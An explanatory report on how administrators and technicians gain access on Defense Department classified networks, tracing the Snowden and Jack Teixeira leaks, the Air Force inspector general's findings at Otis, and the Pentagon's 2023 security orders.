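# Administrator privileges in Defense Department networks after the 2023 Discord leak

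## What can an administrator of a classified network see and do?

An administrator holds a privileged account in order to run or repair a computer system. Unlike an ordinary user's account, a privileged account can change the system, its users or its stored data. On the classified networks of the United States Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), administrators maintain the machines that hold military plans and intelligence reports. Some are enlisted technicians, and others are civil servants or contractors' staff. Their access became a public issue in April 2023, when the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting top-secret intelligence on the chat platform Discord. The government had made promises about administrators after a similar problem with Edward Snowden ten years earlier.

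### The networks and who runs them

The department has a separate network for each broad level of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, and SIPRNet carries work up to the secret level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's central supplier of communications, provides both. For NIPRNet, DISA's *SBU IP* lists e-mail, web services, file transfer and a protected route to the public internet. DISA's *Secret IP* lists the same office applications for SIPRNet, so SIPRNet users see something close to an ordinary office network. It also lists a gateway to secret-level information from other federal agencies, the intelligence community and allies.

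Top-secret work runs on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, or JWICS, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) provides. It began as a network for the intelligence agencies and has since spread well beyond them, according to the Department of War's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*. DIA's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, traced it to the Gulf War, when the agency needed a way to send secure voice and video to the Pentagon. Cossa put the number of users at more than a million, Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

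DIA hosts much of JWICS in its own data centres, Cossa said in DefenseScoop's *Defense Intelligence Agency confronts data access challenges in complex move*. The Air Force also has its own JWICS programme, and *Intelligence communications systems migrate worldwide* (Bultman, 2017) described its effort to merge the older Air Force and Air National Guard portions into one. A technician on a Guard base can therefore maintain equipment on JWICS even though the network as a whole belongs to DIA.

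The division of labour on the two lower networks is shifting. Harper (2026) reported in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* that DISA is to oversee the transfer of the combatant commands' everyday NIPRNet and SIPRNet systems to a common network, DoDNet, by the end of fiscal 2028. Combatant commands are the joint headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a function. In August 2026 DISA was still asking companies what they could offer, so the commands' own arrangements largely stand for now.

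### Clearance, SCI and need to know

A clearance is a finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level: confidential, secret or top secret. Some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), requires further approval even for people with a top-secret clearance, usually because it would expose the source or method behind it.

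Need to know is the requirement that a cleared person also need the particular information for an assigned duty. Clearance and SCI approval attach to the person and last for years, so a computer can look them up as it would a job title. But need to know depends on both the person and the information, and it changes when the person's task changes. An analyst who covers one country's navy may have no need for reports on another's, even with the right clearance and approvals for both.

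A technician who repairs JWICS equipment will see file names, error messages and documents left open on screens, and so must hold the same clearance and SCI approval as the analysts who use it. The technician then meets two of the three requirements for access to the analysts' material and lacks only a need to know.

### Repairing a file server

Suppose an intelligence unit calls a technician because its shared folder has become slow and some of its documents will not open. The repair involves three different powers that people often call "access".

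When the technician logs in, the network confirms the technician's identity and that the account is valid, then provides a desktop, e-mail and a browser. Logging in grants access to the network but does not determine whether the technician may open a particular document.

Reading is a separate matter. From that desktop, with the ordinary account, the technician can visit the sites that intelligence organisations publish on the network. Where a site's owner has added a check of their own, such as membership of a project group, the technician may meet a refusal. Where the owner has added none, the log-in is enough, and the technician can read what an analyst reads. Nothing on those pages helps to mend a file server. (It was JWICS access, the Air Force found, that let Teixeira view intelligence content, as Breaking Defense reported.)

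The technician switches to a privileged account to make the repair. The shared folder has a list of the people and groups who may open it, and the server checks this list whenever anyone requests a file. The list restricts ordinary users, but the technician can add a name to it, take ownership of the folder, or reset the password of someone who has access. The technician can also bypass the list, for example by restoring a backup onto another machine or attaching the disk to a computer that does not enforce it.

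An administrator can also bypass an application's own access checks. A document portal may hide a report from everyone outside one project, but the report is still stored in a database, which is kept in files on a disk. Whoever administers the database or the machine it runs on can copy those files without going through the portal, so the portal's log will show no request. Encryption reduces this risk if the administrator cannot reach the keys, since a copied disk is then unreadable. But a server has to decrypt a file to deliver it, and a person who controls the running server can often get the file or the key at that moment.

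For example, the House Intelligence Committee found that Snowden searched the personal network drives of people involved in hiring for a job he had applied for, looking for personnel and promotion files. Those files were not on any published page. SecurityWeek's summary of the committee's report attributed his ability to search colleagues' drives to his access as a network administrator.

None of the three powers implies the others. An analyst can log in and read without a privileged account. Privileged accounts cover particular systems, so a technician may be able to reconfigure a router but not open the shared folder. A remedy for one power can therefore leave another untouched. Taking away a technician's privileged account doesn't restrict access to the open web pages, and locking those pages doesn't restrict access to the disk.

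Carrying information out of the building takes a further step, which some organisations authorise separately. At the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications, only a "data transfer agent" may move data to or from a system on removable media. An administrator can also be a data transfer agent.

### Why maintenance seems to require so much

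A slow folder might come from a failing disk, a damaged permission list, an overloaded switch or a fault in the directory that stores everyone's log-in details. A technician with rights over only one of these has to find a colleague to check the next, perhaps at three in the morning on a base with one person on shift. Managers who want the folder fixed will tend to grant broad rights once and leave them in place.

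However, technicians can do much of their work without opening a document, including replacing disks, installing security updates and monitoring response times. Backup software copies files without displaying them. A technician can check that a restored file is intact by comparing checksums (short numbers computed from a file's contents, which change if the contents do) or by asking the folder's owner to open it, and can test permissions with a dummy document. Encryption can further separate the work from the contents between sites. SIPRNet customers must supply their own encryption devices, so people who maintain only the lines beyond those devices handle scrambled traffic.

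A few jobs do expose the technician to the contents of documents. One is recovering a corrupted report. Another is cleaning up after a "spill", when someone has put a secret document on an unclassified system, because the technician has to find every copy and confirm it is the right document. In such cases the owner of the material can sit beside the technician or do the reading.

An administrator's task may not require reading files but may still give them the right to do so. A backup program, for example, must be able to open every file, so whoever controls the program can open them too. Closing that gap takes either privileged access management tools, which lend an administrator rights for one task and record their use, or a second person.

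The security technologist Bruce Schneier warned in *Protecting Against Leakers* that limiting employees to the information they need can hamper an organisation whose needs keep changing, and that two-person control can double personnel costs. He thought the best defence was to have fewer trusted people. That is reasonable, but an organisation with fewer administrators may give each of them more to administer, so one badly chosen administrator could do more damage.

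### WikiLeaks, Snowden and the first reforms

The government's first large attempt at the problem followed a leak by Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who was not an administrator. In 2010 WikiLeaks published military and diplomatic documents that Manning had copied from classified networks. Wikipedia's *Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System* names JWICS as one of the networks Manning used. Manning's job was to read intelligence, and an analyst's ordinary account gave enough access to copy the documents.

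President Obama responded with Executive Order 13587, signed on 7 October 2011 and published in the Federal Register as *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011). The order required every agency that operates or uses a classified network to name a senior official for safeguarding, build a programme to detect insider threats and assess its own compliance each year. It directed an interagency task force to write binding minimum standards, and made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical safeguards.

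The White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* (2011), a fact sheet issued the same day, listed work already in progress. Agencies had cut the number of users allowed to write to removable media. They were also tightening identity checks and introducing controls meant to match each user's access to their assigned role. The fact sheet also warned against undoing the progress in information sharing since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials were trying to narrow access while protecting sharing, which is hard to do on a network that a million people use to share information.

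The White House issued the *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) on 21 November 2012. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) counts 26 standards. Agencies had to be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks (now called user activity monitoring), train every cleared employee, and bring security, personnel and network records together for analysis. On a network like JWICS, where one agency supplies the connection and another uses it, the two must agree in writing how the supplier will detect suspicious behaviour and report it to the other agency's security staff.

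The standards set no separate or stricter rule for people with privileged accounts, such as administrators, though agencies could adopt one. Their full text, in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), covers everyone who "operate[s] or access[es]" a classified network, including contractors, so administrators fall under the general duty. Insider-threat staff must be able to obtain records of a person's level of network access.

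Snowden's disclosures came in June 2013, after both documents. He worked for a contractor, and the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, described him as a system administrator with a top-secret clearance, Rappler reported. According to the Defense Department's Inspector General, he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from NSA systems in Hawaii between August 2012 and May 2013. The theft began before the standards existed and ended within half a year of their introduction, so it is little evidence of how they would have performed once fully working. It does mean that an agency jointly responsible for safeguarding the government's classified networks did not adequately control its own administrators.

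According to The Washington Times (2013), Alexander told Congress that the NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, with that kind of authority in some part of its networks, and the agency planned a two-person system so that no administrator could change a network alone. Server rooms would stay locked and open only to a team of two. In August he said that automation would let the intelligence agencies cut the number of system administrators by 90 per cent, HuffPost reported.

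Three years later, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General checked part of this in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The NSA had set itself 40 measures after the breach and told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. The auditors examined seven that concerned privileged access and visited four sites. Two of the measures had worked. The agency had counted its administrators and sorted privileged accounts into tiers, so that people received rights according to their tasks. Two other measures were half done. The NSA had two-person control over data centres, but at three of the four sites the auditors found server racks or other sensitive equipment unlocked. The extra log-in step for administrators did not cover all of them.

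The remaining three had failed, including the effort to reduce the number of privileged users. Before the breach, the NSA did not know how many people held privileged access. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. In the summer of 2013 it stripped many users of their rights and made them reapply by e-mail. It reported the result as a reduction, although it had no reliable earlier figure for comparison. The number of privileged users then rose steadily, and the number of data transfer agents also rose. Technology to monitor privileged users was only partly in place. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed the lack of an overall strategy. The NSA replied that it had acted tactically in an emergency and that no plan could remove the risk entirely. The auditors accepted both points but did not change their findings.

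The audit, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) covered after the government declassified it, dealt only with the NSA's own systems. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quoted earlier remarks by Alexander, who had also said that locked server rooms and two-person teams would spread to the Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies after a trial at the NSA. Alexander counted some 15,000 sites to fix at the NSA alone.

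## How did a maintenance technician read intelligence he did not need?

As far as the public record shows, Jack Teixeira found the intelligence he leaked much as an analyst would have, by searching for reports and reading them at a secure workstation on Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. His maintenance job came with a JWICS log-in, which gave him access to a great deal of intelligence. On four occasions in the nine months before his arrest, colleagues noticed what he was doing.

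Two Air Force documents explain how this could happen. Inspectors visited Teixeira's unit from 3 to 8 May 2023 and reported their findings in the Air Force Inspector General's *Directed Inspection on 102 ISRG, Otis ANGB MA* (2023). The wider inquiry, the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), was complete in August. The Air Force disclosed its findings on 11 December, after learning that The Washington Post was about to publish its own investigation, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. The investigators examined the unit's compliance with security rules and left Teixeira's own actions and motives to the FBI and the Justice Department, so they reported more about his supervisors than about what he did on the computer.

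### From the clearance to the arrest

Teixeira enlisted on 26 September 2019, and officials approved his top-secret clearance and SCI access on 29 June 2021. That October he began the first of two consecutive tours in federal service at his home base. He belonged to the 102nd Intelligence Support Squadron, which maintained the computers used by the 102nd Intelligence Wing's intelligence units. *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts) gives his main responsibility as maintaining and troubleshooting other members' classified workstations.

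He began posting secrets within months, in about January 2022 according to prosecutors, or in February according to the Inspector General, who relied on the FBI. At first he typed out passages. He reportedly became worried about being caught transcribing in the secure work centre, and around January 2023 he began taking documents home to photograph.

The Inspector General described four occasions on which people in the unit noticed his interest in intelligence.

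| Date | What colleagues noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence on top-secret websites | A report to his supervisor, but nothing in writing |
| 15 September 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence again and writing on a post-it note | Orders to shred the note, stop taking notes and stop research for which he had no need to know; a memorandum for the file |
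| 25 October 2022 | Very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing, and attempts to answer others with what seemed to be top-secret material | An order to "cease and desist" from "deep dives"; a second memorandum |
| 30 January 2023 | Teixeira viewing intelligence yet again | A third memorandum, discussion among squadron leaders and a much reduced account to security officials |

Nobody checked what he had written on the note in September, or whether he shredded it. In October, leaders questioned the classification of what he was citing. He replied that it was classified but also available from open sources, which they did not believe. Nobody reported the first three incidents to the proper security official. After the fourth, security officials received neither the memoranda nor an accurate description of the problem, and they did not investigate.

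Teixeira had probably been posting for about half a year when a colleague first caught him reading intelligence, so a report from his unit could not have prevented the leak entirely. But the Inspector General estimated that proper reporting would have ended the disclosures several months earlier. A report in September 2022 would have reached security officials about four months before he started posting photographs.

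FBI agents arrested Jack Teixeira on 13 April 2023. By then, scores of the leaked documents had come to public attention, as CBS News noted in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed" to take action*.

### The plea and the sentences

A federal grand jury indicted Teixeira in June 2023 on six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information under the Espionage Act. He first pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty to all six in March 2024. The Justice Department said he had acknowledged removing material clearly marked secret, top secret and SCI from a secure location by the start of 2022. In exchange for his guilty plea, prosecutors agreed to bring no further Espionage Act charges, Good Morning America reported. He also had to answer questions from the Defense and Justice Departments and return any sensitive material he still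 held.

The government asked for nearly 17 years in prison, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). On 12 November 2024, Judge Indira Talwani sentenced Teixeira to 15 years, followed by three years of supervised release. She told him it was unfortunate that others had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

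The Air Force tried him separately in March 2025, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. He was accused of disposing of an iPad, a hard drive and a phone before his arrest and telling someone to delete his Discord messages, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*. Prosecutors dropped a second charge, disobeying orders, under the plea agreement, ABC News reported under the same headline. The military judge, Vicki Marcus, gave him a dishonourable discharge with no further confinement. Marcus rejected the prosecution's request for a reprimand and a demotion, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025). He formally remained an airman at that point, pending an automatic appeal.

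Teixeira pleaded guilty to the federal charges, so no trial tested the evidence of how he obtained each document. The loss of his devices may also have kept investigators from learning everything he took.

### Why the warnings went no further

The Air Force Inspector General found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they had to report what they had seen and intentionally did not report it fully. Some in the unit feared that security officials would "overreact". Task & Purpose reported that the Air Force found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing anything. They knew he kept reading intelligence after being ordered to stop, and they treated it as a disciplinary matter within the squadron.

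The reporting rules were easy to confuse. Personnel had to report any actual or possible compromise of sensitive compartmented information (SCI) to the proper security official, but some Air Force and Defense Department instructions let them report other incidents to their chain of command. Members of the wing confused the two requirements, and some part-time members told inspectors from the Air Force Inspector General's office that their responsibility ended once they had notified a supervisor.

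Formal discipline was also slow. Because Teixeira was on federal service, his local supervisors had to coordinate any punishment with another squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Witnesses said the delay tempted supervisors to settle for a verbal warning or a memorandum, which needed no coordination. Airmen could collect several memoranda without anyone senior noticing. Leaders regarded a memorandum as a serious warning, but most of the full-time members the inspectors interviewed called it a "slap on the wrist".

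The wing also did not know that Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information. The officials who decided on his clearance judged that it did not disqualify him and told the wing only their decision. The Inspector General thought he could have been a candidate for closer monitoring, and that his supervisors might have acted sooner if they had known.

Inspectors found the unit's information security programme out of compliance in ways that had little to do with computers. Eighteen of 22 notebooks of classified working papers lacked proper markings. The security office kept no record of who knew the combinations to containers holding SCI. An outside inspection in October 2021, the month Teixeira began his first federal tour, had raised no information security concerns. The wing's inspector general did not flag the programme as a significant problem until February 2023.

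Most people who worked in the unit thought security was good. Air Force inspectors questioned 199 members weeks after their colleague's arrest, and the 87 full-time members rated enforcement of the rules 8.31 out of 10 on average. The Inspector General did not validate these opinions. Members also said they had worked together for years and knew that everyone in the building held the right clearance, so they left computers unlocked and did not challenge people without badges. An analyst could have exploited that trust as easily as a technician, but other failures in the unit involved technicians more directly.

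### The "know your why" briefings

The support squadron was somewhat separate from the squadrons whose computers it maintained, because its members did not take part in intelligence missions. Its leaders wanted the technicians to feel included and to understand why the network mattered. Under an effort called "know your why", they encouraged the technicians, including Teixeira, to attend weekly intelligence briefings.

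The Air Force Inspector General called these briefings improper. They gave technicians more highly classified information than they needed to understand the unit's mission, and made it unclear when a colleague should question someone's need to know. A supervisor who has encouraged a technician to hear classified analysis every week cannot easily object when the technician reads about the same subject at a desk. Teixeira's questions at an intelligence briefing on 25 October drew attention because they were so detailed, not because a technician was present.

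Squadron leaders had justified the briefings as a way for technicians to understand their contribution. Fewer than ten members of the group told the Air Force Inspector General that they had been concerned or confused about how the briefings fit with the need-to-know requirement.

A technician who knows that an outage will interrupt a mission has a reason to hurry. But a supervisor can explain that a server supports a nighttime operation, and how quickly it must be restored, without describing the intelligence on it. The support squadron regularly did maintenance and troubleshooting with two other technical units, and the inspectors noted that none of them needed to discuss classified information or missions to do this work.

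### System access as permission to read

Some people in the wing believed that anyone with a top-secret clearance, SCI approval and an account could examine whatever they found on JWICS. The Air Force Inspector General described this as conflating system access with need to know. The investigation found that IT specialists need access to systems to maintain them, but "do not require access to intelligence content or products" for that purpose. It also found that the distinction between system access and need to know was most blurred for system administrators.

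Part of the explanation is that a technician may have a good reason to be at almost any terminal, so someone passing the desk could easily take an open intelligence page for part of a repair. By contrast, a colleague may notice when an analyst assigned to one region reads reports outside that assignment.

The official definition of need to know gave colleagues limited help. Under a 1995 executive order, the person who holds classified information decides whether someone else requires it. That works for a paper report in a safe, because its holder can ask questions before handing it over, but no holder is present when a technician opens a web page. For top-secret SCI, the principle had been extended to readers, who could acquire only what was essential to their assigned duties. Teixeira's searches broke that rule. But the Inspector General found the rule in only a limited number of security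 standards, and many people in the unit still thought enforcing need to know was up to others.

The layout of the building made the confusion worse. The Air Force Inspector General found that the technicians worked on the open operations floor, close to the intelligence units and with no permanent barrier between them. Anyone sitting there could see other people's screens, and members assumed that people they recognized on the floor had access. A sister group at the base had more physical barriers. Members suggested moving the technicians' area off the floor. They also suggested a visible sign of what each person was currently permitted to see, because they had noticed colleagues still assuming a person had a need to know long after that person's duties had changed.

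Some sites on SIPRNet and JWICS require a digital certificate, a file that proves who the user is, in addition to a log-in. An agent with no connection to Otis handled the unit's certificate requests without validating them or coordinating approval with the requesting agency. Nobody at the base could manage the certificates as people changed jobs, and some part-time members listed unnecessary certificates among the unit's weaknesses. A site that required a certificate could therefore be relying on one that nobody had matched to the user's duties. The inspectors did not say whether Teixeira held any certificates he should not have had.

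Once the technician's supervisors became suspicious, they had little evidence beyond what colleagues had seen on his screen. Security officers told investigators that they could not check what he had viewed. This made it hard to enforce an order to stop reading intelligence, and the unit learned that he had disobeyed it only when another member happened to see his screen in January.

### Night shifts and printing

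Teixeira worked nights on a crew of three that had the top-secret facility to itself when no intelligence mission was running. According to the Air Force Inspector General, the crew's main duties were to make sure the heating, ventilation and air conditioning worked and to answer the phones. Crew members also did maintenance inspections and other tasks, which could leave each of them alone for hours in a different part of the building. The facility was approved for open storage, so staff could leave classified material outside a safe.

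The crew did not need to read intelligence on JWICS to maintain the air conditioning or the phones. Some maintenance may have required logging in, but the crew could log in all night, whether or not the work required it.

The technicians also received less professional supervision than the analysts. The group's quality control staff checked the intelligence specialties but did not train or oversee people in cyber defence operations. Members of the wing's communications unit told Air Force Inspector General inspectors that the support squadron's technicians often asked for help with basic processes, especially at night. The inspectors could not tell whether poor training, weak quality control or thin staffing was to blame. The facility ran around the clock but had no full-time security officer on overnight shifts.

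The unit also had no permission controls to monitor print jobs and no rules for what people printed. The Inspector General concluded that any member of the night shift could visit JWICS sites and print large quantities without supervision or detection. According to Good Morning America, a prosecutor said at the plea hearing that Teixeira had "accessed and printed hundreds of classified documents".

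When the inspectors asked for suggestions, members proposed limiting which accounts could print, putting physical restrictions on the printers, having two people track printed material and someone verify its shredding, and keeping opaque bags off the operations floor. These controls might have stopped or exposed Teixeira once he began carrying documents home. They would have done less in the first year, when he was copying out text, because a technician alone with a screen can take notes or memorise a paragraph without printing anything.

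### Was it an abuse of administrator privileges?

The public evidence does not show that Teixeira used a privileged account to get past controls that would have stopped an ordinary user. People often describe the leak in a way that suggests he did, which is understandable because he was a computer technician.

Colleagues saw the technician viewing websites, writing on a note and talking at a briefing. Prosecutors said that he ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his duties from a secure workstation. An analyst with an ordinary account can do all of these things. The Inspector General attributed his ability to view intelligence to his JWICS access, and the conclusion about night-time printing applied to anyone on the shift, whatever their account rights. Neither the Inspector General's findings nor the prosecutors' account describes him bypassing a permission list or searching colleagues'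 personal drives, as Snowden did.

The criminal charges fit this reading but do not prove it. All six federal counts concern keeping and transmitting defence information, and none is for breaking into an account or exceeding his rights on a computer. However, prosecutors could prove those counts without showing how he reached each document, so they had little reason to add a charge about the method.

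Teixeira may still have held some privileged rights, as people who repair other people's workstations normally do. Neither the Inspector General nor the prosecutors published a list of his accounts or a log of their use, and his job titles do not show what rights he had. The Inspector General called him a cyber transport systems apprentice and the U.S. Attorney's Office a cyber defence operations journeyman, while CBS News described the work as laying fibre-optic cable and helping the unit with its technology. The longer, redacted version of the investigation also mentions an external drive in July 2022 that remains unexplained. A drive can carry far more than a printer can produce, so an explanation might change the account of the leak. Part of the investigation is in a classified annex, which may hold more about his accounts and searches.

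The evidence best supports the view that Teixeira abused the ordinary reading access that came with his job as an administrator. The job gave him a network log-in and quiet hours in which to use it. Limiting his ordinary account to the sites he needed for maintenance could have stopped him from reading the intelligence, but revoking his privileged rights after each repair would not have.

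## What did the Pentagon and the Air Force order, and what was done?

Between April and June 2023, the leaders of the Defense Department issued several orders on protecting classified information, and the Air Force added its own. Most of the orders required organisations to follow existing rules. Only one is known to have mentioned privileged accounts. In that memorandum, dated 24 April, the department's chief information officer told system owners to remove privileged accounts that people no longer needed. The public record contains much less about what happened afterwards than about the orders.

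### The interim order of April 2023

On 12 April, the day before the arrest, the deputy secretary reminded staff in a Department of Defense (2023) memorandum that a classified document stays classified after someone leaks it. Two days later, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day review of security policy. On 17 April, before the review was finished, he issued an interim order in a Department of Defense (2023) memorandum to all personnel, giving components until 2 May to report how well they were following existing standards.

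Much of the order concerned paper documents and workplace security, with rules on locked containers, approved couriers, clean desks, end-of-day checks and yearly training. Austin also repeated an existing ban on putting non-public information on private messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal. The largest new task was for components outside the intelligence community to check whether each of their people with SCI approval still needed it.

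Anyone who learned of a possible compromise had to tell both the chain of command and the security manager. This makes it harder to believe, as some part-time members at Otis did, that telling a supervisor was enough. But the rule applies only once someone thinks information may have been compromised. A supervisor who regards unneeded reading as a disciplinary matter, as Teixeira's did, could still conclude that there was nothing to report.

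Austin told components to review their access controls, audit records and user activity monitoring on classified networks, and to follow "least privilege" in access to classified data. Under that principle, a person or program should have only the rights a task requires. The order mentioned the principle only for access to classified data, but security engineers usually apply it to rights over machines as well, which would include an administrator's power to change a permission list.

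The order also listed steps that officials might take next, including allowing printing from JWICS only by exception and searching more of the people who enter and leave rooms approved for SCI. Both would have mattered at Otis, where anyone on the night shift could print in bulk. Austin did not require either step, and there is no public confirmation that JWICS printing was restricted this way across the department. A print restriction also depends on the people who run the print server, since they can usually change who is allowed to print.

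### The one order that named privileged accounts

The chief information officer, John Sherman, issued his own memorandum a week later. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO issues ‘data call’ to assess compliance with information security protocols*, owners of data repositories had to restrict access according to need to know, "not simply level of clearance". They also had to limit printing, review distribution lists and require encrypted e-mail. The components' chief information officers had until 26 May to certify that their systems complied, and Sherman planned to keep a scorecard of the results.

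Sherman told system owners to remove privileged accounts and access from people who no longer needed them. This would affect a technician who had changed jobs and kept the old account. It would not affect technicians still in their jobs, as Teixeira was when the FBI arrested him, because they still needed an account, however broad its rights.

System owners also had to reduce the privileges with which software runs. A reviewer may find few privileges to remove from a backup program, because it has to read whatever it backs up.

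Nextgov's *DOD components on the clock to certify compliance with classified access rules* (2023) reported that the order covered both SIPRNet and top-secret systems such as JWICS. Components had to switch on auditing and put monitoring tools on classified computers. But for systems that carry SCI, they were to report through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Sherman's scorecard may therefore contain little about the network Teixeira used. The organisations that ran the systems certified their own compliance, and the results are not public.

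### The 45-day review

The under secretary of defense for intelligence and security led the wider review with Sherman and the department's director of administration. The reviewers relied heavily on components' reports about themselves. Clark (2023), in *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review*, described detailed questionnaires on personnel security, physical security, training and the handling of information.

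Air & Space Forces Magazine called this kind of self-assessment consistent with industry practice against insider threats. It is a quick way to survey an organisation as large as the Defense Department, and units can report gaps they know about, such as a missing register or guard. It works less well when a unit does not know it has a problem. Members at Otis, for example, had rated their own unit's security highly.

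A defence official said the reviewers found no "single point of failure" (Air Force Times, *Pentagon to tighten controls over classified info after major leak*, 2023). They concluded that the overwhelming majority of people with access followed the rules. *DOD working new information security policies following leak* (Bertuca, 2023) reported that officials saw no systemic problem but saw steady growth in the number of secure facilities and of people with access. Oversight had not kept pace with that growth (CBS News, *Pentagon to tighten oversight of handling classified information in wake of leaks*).

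The review did not focus on Teixeira's case, Time reported, and the department released only a fact sheet about the review. The Air Force completed its inquiry two months later, too late for its finding that the line between system access and need to know was most blurred for administrators to shape the recommendations. The fact sheet warned against an "overcorrection" that would slow intelligence sharing, much as the White House had warned in 2011.

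### Austin's memo of 30 June 2023

Austin approved the review's findings and issued a second memo based on them. DefenseScoop counted 14 directives in the memo, and Federal News Network and *Here's how the Pentagon plans to prevent more secret data leaks* (Schogol, 2023) described the main ones. The memo does not mention administrators or privileged accounts, but several of its actions could affect them indirectly.

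| Action | Possible effect on an administrator |
|---|---|
| By 31 August 2023, plan to enter all personnel in the department's security databases and assign each to a security management office | The office could learn that a technician has moved and ask system owners to close old accounts |
| Confirm that people in components outside the intelligence community still need SCI access and have signed a non-disclosure agreement | Technicians who no longer work on top-secret equipment could lose their approval |
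| Bring secure facilities up to standard and record them in central registers | No direct effect on accounts |
| Keep personal devices out of secure facilities and budget for equipment that detects them | Photographing a screen becomes riskier |
| Require Top Secret Control Officers | An officer could keep track of removable disks and drives |
| Draw up a phased plan to manage access to classified data | This depends on whether the plan covers files on servers as well as published pages |
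| With the Air Force, test ways of giving commanders the results of continuous vetting | A supervisor could learn of a concern about a technician |
| Within 90 days, plan a joint office for insider threats | The office would oversee activity monitoring, including that of administrators |

Continuous vetting means automated checks on people with security clearances between their formal investigations. The trial with the Air Force directly addressed a failure at Otis, where Teixeira's wing had not known that his background check turned up negative information. The trial would help only if such information reached a supervisor who was prepared to act on it.

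The SCI check may do little to limit administrators' access, because a JWICS technician's job does still require approval. The check can remove people who have moved to other work, but it does not cover which intelligence the remaining technicians may read. Austin had already ordered a complete SCI review in April, so the June instruction suggests that he did not consider the matter finished.

Device detection addresses a real risk, because someone can photograph a screen with a phone without leaving a record on the network. But it would not have found Teixeira's notes or the documents he carried home.

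The last action, the phased plan, was the most relevant to what went wrong. Austin asked for an approach that would increase accountability for classified data, manage access to it and make it more secure. Schogol reported that, according to a senior defence official, the department did not intend to limit who had access to JWICS. It wanted procedures to ensure that people on the network could reach only the information they needed to know. Technicians would therefore keep their log-ins, and any protection against a repeat of Teixeira's searches would have to come from controls on the information itself.

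### What a Top Secret Control Officer can count

The requirement for a control officer is the most concrete of these measures and the easiest to trace in later documents. The Department of Defense's multivolume manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) sets out the rules for the role. A control officer keeps a register of an office's top-secret material and records each item's receipt, copying, transfer, downgrading, declassification and destruction. The officer also makes sure that someone counts the holdings at least once a year. A large archive may limit the count to items used in the past year, plus a tenth of the rest.

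This works well for objects. If a numbered report is missing from the safe where the register lists it, the last person who signed for it has to explain why.

When someone reads or copies a file on a server, the original stays where it was, so there is no such warning. The server also makes copies for backups and search indexes, far too many for an officer to enter in a register by hand. A printout does belong in a register, but the officer first has to learn of it from the person who printed it or from a print log. To keep track of who reads a file, the department needs audit records that a computer creates automatically, and someone to examine them.

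The manual's register covers only paper and physical media such as disk drives, and it excludes SCI, which has separate accounting rules. Ordinary top-secret documents may also follow the SCI rules while they stay inside a room approved for SCI, and they go back on the register only when someone takes them out. Teixeira worked in such a room and read intelligence on a network built to carry SCI. A control officer at Otis would have had little to count until Teixeira left the building with a document, which he was unlikely to sign out.

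The role fits some administrators better, because technicians handle backup disks, failed drives awaiting destruction and removable media for moving software between networks, all of which can go missing. A register would show if a technician failed to return one of these items, but it would not reveal a private drive that nobody had entered.

The rules were also unclear on whether components had to appoint these officers. In April Austin told components to comply with "policy requirements" to designate one, but cited the part of the manual under which the role is optional. In July the senior official admitted to reporters that it was optional and gave this as an example of the ambiguity the department wanted to remove, Schogol reported.

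The ambiguity remained a year and a half later. The department changed the manual's first volume on 17 January 2025, chiefly to remove passages about who may classify information in the first place, but kept the sentence saying that control officers "are not required". The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, has entries as late as July 2026 and shows no further change to that volume. The department may have imposed the requirement through separate guidance, but a security manager who checks the manual will still read that the role is optional.

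### The Air Force's own measures

In April 2023, the Air Force sent inspectors to Teixeira's wing, reviewed its own policies and ordered every Air Force and Space Force unit to hold a security stand-down (a pause in normal work for checks and training) within 30 days, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. It also gave the wing's intelligence mission to other units.

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the service may have become "a little bit lax" about enforcing need to know, according to Defense One's *Tighten Access to Classified Info, Air Force Secretary Says* (2023). On 18 April, Kendall and the chiefs of the Air Force and Space Force wrote to all their personnel that access to classified information required a need to know as well as a clearance and training. They made everyone responsible for enforcing the rule and asked them to be "continually alert" for people who broke it.

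Commanders share that duty, but the letter included no specific check for them to make. An instruction to be alert is also hard to apply to technicians, because a colleague can mistake their reading for part of a repair.

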